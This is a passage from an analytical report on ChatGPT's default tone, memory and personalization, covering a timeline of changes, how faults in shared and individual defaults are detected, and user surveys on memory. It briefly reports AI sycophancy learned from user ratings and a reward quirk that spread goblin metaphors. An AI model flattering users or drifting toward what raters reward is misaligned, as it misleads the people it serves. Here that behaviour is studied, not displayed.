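| Date | Change to the default | Change for individual users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, with a warmer tone | Revised tone presets |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, which keeps the warmer tone | Controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists |
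| January 2026 | More conversational | None |
| February 2026 | More measured | GPT-4o retired |
| March 2026 | Fewer caveats and teasers | Nerdy preset removed |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, with tighter answers and fewer emojis | More use of past chats, files and Gmail |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6, with more focused answers | Slider or button for more reasoning |
| October 2026 | GPT-6, which can combine text with visuals and interactive tools | None |

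The new controls did not end the complaints or the changes to the default. When the warmth control arrived in December, some users were already unhappy with GPT-5.2's tone, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI also kept adjusting emojis, announcing more in January 2025 and slightly fewer in March 2025, then cutting back on "gratuitous" ones in May 2026. These changes could mean that any default annoys somebody, or that OpenAI had not yet found the one that suits most people.

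The May 2026 update combined a common default with individual ones. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that everyone got the new model, but at first it drew more on personal context only for Plus and Pro users on the web. Paying users could keep the previous model for three months, as they could when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1. In August 2025, by contrast, they had lost a familiar model on the day its replacement arrived.

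Figures for how many people choose a particular setting are rare, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 70% of those using ChatGPT's health feature had let it use their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI made that permission the default for new connections, except for users who had already chosen a different general permission for plugins.

This is nearly the same split as in the 100-user case, where 70 people wanted brief answers, but here the two possible mistakes differ more in how much harm they do. A user who gets an unwanted permission request loses a few seconds, while a user whose medical records appear in an unrelated answer may be upset for much longer. The 70% were also people who had already connected their records, and later users may be more cautious.

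### Why a shared fault is easier to notice

These incidents may show that no common tone can suit everyone, so an assistant should adapt to each person. The August 2025 reaction supports this somewhat, because people who valued GPT-4o's warmth were unhappy with a tone that OpenAI had thought suitable for everyone. The incidents may instead have been mistakes in training and rollout, which could also happen with individual defaults. This explains the April incident better. Lambert considers the flattery a training and evaluation error rather than a deliberate choice, and also warns that features that differ by user are extremely hard to test.

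With individual defaults, such mistakes could last longer because fewer people would share each one. Suppose one affected user in 100,000 posts about a fault. If the fault affects all 500 million weekly users, about 5,000 people post about it. If it affects one user in 10,000, the expected number of posts is 0.5, so there may be none. Other people can also confirm a shared fault by asking a similar question. When defaults are individual, if Naomi's assistant flatters her and Peter's doesn't, they may both attribute the difference to something she once told hers.

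Users would be least likely to report the faults they enjoy. In April, OpenAI trained one model on everybody's ratings. A system that learned each person's preferred tone from that person's own ratings could make the same mistake one user at a time, by flattering those who rate flattery highly. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, as it does in tests of AI models, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

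ChatGPT's Nerdy preset shows how a fault can start with a small group. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. While training the preset, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. If each response contained at most one mention, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other response to mention a goblin.

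It took OpenAI about four months to find the cause and remove the preset. By then the habit had spread to other styles, and Gizmodo reports that some users were seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation. The comparison with April is unfair in one respect, since talk of goblins is harmless and OpenAI had little reason to hurry. But OpenAI could also sort the responses by preset and see which one mentioned goblins most often. With inferred tones it would lack that advantage, because each user could have a slightly different tone and there would be no preset to sort by.

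A fault in ChatGPT's reasoning settings also took longer to fix than the flattery. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the time its model spent thinking under "Extended", a setting that users had to select. The company restored it 25 days later, on February 4. Fewer people used this setting than the default, but slightly shorter thinking is also harder to notice than constant praise.

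Companies can detect problems through automated monitoring as well as complaints. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. Similar monitoring could work for individual defaults, but only for problems the company has thought to measure, and OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy in April 2025.

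A fault in a common default also does more damage before anyone fixes it. A fault that reaches every user for three and a half days causes as much exposure as one that reaches 2.5% of users for 140 days. Faster detection is therefore an advantage only if the company also acts quickly. The company could get some benefits of both designs by keeping a small random group of users on the common default and comparing them with everyone else over several months. This would provide the control group that was missing in 2025, although comparing overall averages could still miss a fault that affects only a few people.

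## Surveys and interviews on memory and personalization

The posts protesting ChatGPT's tone in 2025 came from people who chose to speak up, so they don't show what other users wanted. Surveys can reach some of the users who stayed silent, and the larger ones estimate how common a view is, at least among people who join online panels. Interviews with a dozen or so users can't do that, but they bring out reasons that a multiple-choice question would miss.

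### Who knows about memory

Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized*, watched 20 people at a US public university build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts, which all of them had used for at least a year. In interviews afterwards, 15 knew that information could pass from one conversation to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Because the sample is small, the share of similar users familiar with these features could be from about 36% to 81%. The participants were 19 to 36 years old and most had programming experience, so the general public may well know less.

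Fourteen of the 20 participants had saved memories and read through them during the study. They found most of the memories accurate, though some were outdated or came from one-off chats. One participant discovered a stored date of birth and decided to delete it.

People also noticed only some of the personalization. Thirteen said ChatGPT had tailored the content of their website, for example by filling in their professional background, but nobody mentioned the design or the code. In a separate experiment, Entezami and Endres had two models build 800 websites for invented people. Changing only the person's name and age changed the colors, sections and amount of code. People surveyed about how much their assistant personalizes will therefore leave out the changes they can't see.

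Some users misunderstand what memory is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as the current chat. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, where strangers might access them. One didn't know whether ChatGPT had a memory at all. The two mistaken beliefs would distort a survey in opposite directions, because the first makes memory seem harmless and the second makes it seem worse than a private profile.

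People can also know about memory without being able to control it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget*, asked 15 people to deal with something they didn't want a prototype assistant to keep. Only three found the memory screen unaided. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which in ChatGPT would have left a saved memory in place. All 15 used AI at least weekly and had wanted an AI to forget something before. People might do better with a product they know.

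DuckDuckGo ran a much larger survey on privacy in general, questioning 1,944 US adults from an online panel in June 2026, according to CyberInsider. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* concludes that people know little about what AI companies do with their chats, and that a third of AI users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo benefits from that conclusion because it sells access to a rival, more private chat service.

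### Telling an assistant and letting it infer

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figures on inference. In this experiment, people preferred models trained on users' ratings to a model that had only read a description of them. In September 2025, after trying the models, 530 people from 52 countries rated six ways of personalizing an AI for usefulness, comfort and their own sense of autonomy. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2, while methods that infer preferences without such input averaged 52.5.

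The 22-point gap is not clear evidence against inferred defaults, because the second average includes physiological responses and psychological traits, the least popular sources. Chat history, the source assistants mostly use, ranked in the middle. People thought it useful but felt it gave them less autonomy. The gap between telling an assistant something and letting it learn from chats is therefore probably smaller than 22 points.

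The "active" methods also include rating the AI's answers. A system that learns from ratings must still predict what the person wants next time, so it also produces an inferred default. Participants seem to have objected more to predictions based on evidence they hadn't meant to give than to prediction itself.

Meta and Stanford University have asked the public related questions in deliberative polls. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Broxmeyer (2024) presented the results of the 2023 poll in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, and Meta summarized the later ones in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

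| Date | Countries | People | What participants supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Using past conversations, if people are informed |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Remembering past conversations, with transparency and user controls |
| November 2025 | India, US | 503 | Adapting to the user's culture, through direct input rather than inference |

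Two summaries of the 2024 poll differ slightly in how they describe support for memory. According to Meta's summary, participants accept memory "as long as" transparency and controls are in place. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they accept it "especially if" these are in place. The first wording implies that people would reject memory without controls, while the second leaves open that they might only like it less. Neither summary reports whether participants wanted memory on or off for a new user.

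The 2025 result comes closest to directly comparing stated and inferred settings, but it concerns culture, which an agent might guess from a person's location or language. Naomi could resent that guess and still be happy for her assistant to notice that she keeps asking for shorter answers.

The people who take part in these polls are also unusually willing to talk about AI. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling firm interviewed over 16,000 people for the 2023 poll, and that fewer than one in ten of them ended up deliberating. The firm weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for participants' interest in AI.

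### When remembered facts are welcome

Some of the website builders wanted an assistant to remember their project but not personal details. One liked ChatGPT keeping track of code but didn't want it to remember personal information, because they thought it should feel like a machine. Another was happy for it to collect any information that improved personalization. Entezami and Endres conclude that people prefer memory limited to a project, at least for software. With that limit, an assistant wouldn't bring up a user's mortgage application in a chat about recipes.

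People who use chatbots for company want nearly the opposite. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was pleased when a companion asked whether her last batch of jasmine had dried yet. But the companion also asked the same user if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. When another user asked for an iced drink, the companion reminded them not to have anything cold.

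The facts in the last two cases were accurate, and turning memory off wouldn't have helped, since that would also have removed the jasmine. Guo and colleagues propose that before each reply, the model decide whether to ignore a memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask first. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies overall, but the researchers haven't yet tested them on users.

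Using memories silently also conflicts with the deliberative polls, whose participants wanted to be informed. Users of companion chatbots, however, disliked it when a chatbot announced that it remembered something. An assistant could satisfy both groups by replying naturally and listing the memories it used where the user can check them, as ChatGPT partly does with its sources.

One user of an AI companion wanted to approve each use of a memory, while others cared more about inspecting and deleting what the companion kept. None of the eight participants argued against being asked for approval, but the sample is too small to show how many users would tolerate the interruptions.

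### What people want assistants to forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues also surveyed 146 US users who had wanted an AI to forget something, and who described 179 incidents in total. The survey shows what these people want to protect, but not how common the experience is, because the researchers recruited only people who had had it.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Some are familiar from privacy law, such as health and religion, but the list also includes loneliness, low self-esteem and conflicts with friends or colleagues. Context also matters within a category. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job. A default that excludes only legally sensitive topics from memory would miss many of these cases.

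The team then built a system that keeps any conversation touching on a protected category out of memory. All 15 categories start out protected, and users can remove any they don't mind having remembered, so this is a common default with easy customization. Of the 15 testers, 12 rated its memory behavior as easier to understand than the ordinary version's.

The system protects too much. A tester who wrote fiction wanted the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, which the system could treat as sensitive. The same tester objected that one sensitive remark would exclude a whole conversation that might have run for months. In a test with 1,300 messages, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94% of the sensitive categories, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Most of the messages were deliberately sensitive, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the labels in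 ordinary chats.

Wanting a chatbot to have memory is also compatible with having memory off by default. Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 362 Indian adolescents and young adults, 68% of whom named privacy as a concern about mental health chatbots. All 14 interviewees nevertheless wanted such a chatbot to store their conversations in some form, and one suggested that it ask permission first. The researchers recommend that it keep nothing unless the user chooses to save a conversation.

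### Tone, length and agreement on one default

Four of the same 14 people found the prototype's answers too short, while others preferred them to ChatGPT's, including one who said that long replies make people anxious. Some participants wanted to choose a personality, because one user might be comfortable with a friend and another with an expert.

The same user can also want different tones at different times. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), one interviewee valued empathy when discussing grief but not when looking for a quick answer, sometimes in the same chat. Another suggested a setting for how much empathy the AI shows. That would help people with stable preferences, but the first interviewee would have to keep changing the setting.

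The *PRISM-X* experiment gives a rough idea of how much is lost by training one model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a small model on the pooled ratings of a diverse group and another to adapt to each person's own ratings. On a 100-point scale, participants scored the pooled version 4.33 points higher than the original model and the individual version 5.78 points higher. Pooling thus achieved about three quarters of the gain from individual adaptation.

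This favors a well-made common default, with some reservations. The ratings were two years old and were of answers under 50 words, so the individual version could learn little about length preferences. Both trained versions also flattered users more than the original did, and people rated flattery higher, so part of what they agreed on may be bad for them.

Public consultations such as OpenAI's measure a different kind of agreement, because they can show which rules most people would accept. Most people could accept a rule in favor of brief answers even if a large minority would then get answers that are too short for them.

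### Why wishes and behavior differ

People often ask for controls they have never used. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a majority of participants (227 people) said selective control over what a chatbot keeps was essential to their willingness to use it. Yet only 14% of those shown an opt-out from model training had used one in earlier emotional conversations. Many may not have known the option existed. People can also reasonably want a control they seldom need. Similarly, people in the forecasting experiments relied more on a model once they could adjust it, even slightly.

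In the same study, the odds that people were willing to use a chatbot were 60% lower when it offered a memory switch than when it offered deletion. People who care a lot about what an assistant keeps may therefore make little use of a control that offers only "on" and "off".

Users who leave saved memories alone haven't necessarily approved of them. Dash and colleagues detected no user request for 96% of the saved ChatGPT memories they examined, so users may never have known about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of which memories people want an assistant to use, points out that even if a system correctly predicts that a user would like it to use a memory, that doesn't mean the user has consented to the system collecting or keeping the information.

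Behavior can be a poor guide even to simple preferences. In *PRISM-X*, people talked to four models side by side. Signals such as which model they wrote to first matched the favorite they named only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. People's stated preferences weren't fully consistent either, since the model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest in 69% of cases. An assistant that infers Ruth's taste from how much she types relies on much weaker evidence than her own answer, though her answer is imperfect too.

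Opinions about chatbots can also change quickly. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), US adults discussed policy proposals with an AI model for about ten minutes. On questions about chatbots, some of which concerned personalization, answers moved by an average of 1.30 points on a 0–10 scale. Some of that movement is the random variation that occurs whenever people answer a question twice, but 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

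People may also be more willing to correct a profile when they are shown it. Kirk and colleagues showed each participant the description of their ideal AI that the participant had written in 2023. Although 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, 47% edited it when given the option. Participants were paid for their time and most edits were small, but the result suggests that an assistant could get many corrections by occasionally showing users their profile instead of waiting for them to find it.

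### What a more useful survey would ask

A survey about memory should ask people to choose between an assistant that remembers from the first day, one that remembers nothing until the user turns memory on, and one that asks before the first chat. A question such as "Do you want more control over your data?" can't help a company choose a default, because almost anyone can say yes without giving anything up. Before people choose, the survey should explain what memory keeps and what they would have to repeat without it, and test whether they have understood. It should also ask separately about sensitive topics and about using memory for ads.

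For tone, the survey could show respondents short and long answers to several of their own questions and ask which they prefer. It could then ask whether they would rather keep the company's setting, choose one themselves, or let the assistant infer one from their chats, given that it would be wrong for one user in five. If the question leaves out the error rate, respondents may compare the common default with an inference they assume is always right.

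The results should include how many people want each option and how much getting the wrong option would bother them. In the 100-user case, to beat a common default, inference has to be right more often than the share of people who want the majority option. If 70% of 500 randomly chosen users wanted brief answers, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so a system with 80% accuracy would be well above the required level, but one with 72% might not be above it.

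Finally, researchers could ask permission to compare people's answers with their actual settings and follow them for several months. If a participant says he wants memory off but it is on, they could show him the setting and see whether he changes it. That would distinguish people who have changed their minds from those who never knew what their initial setting was.
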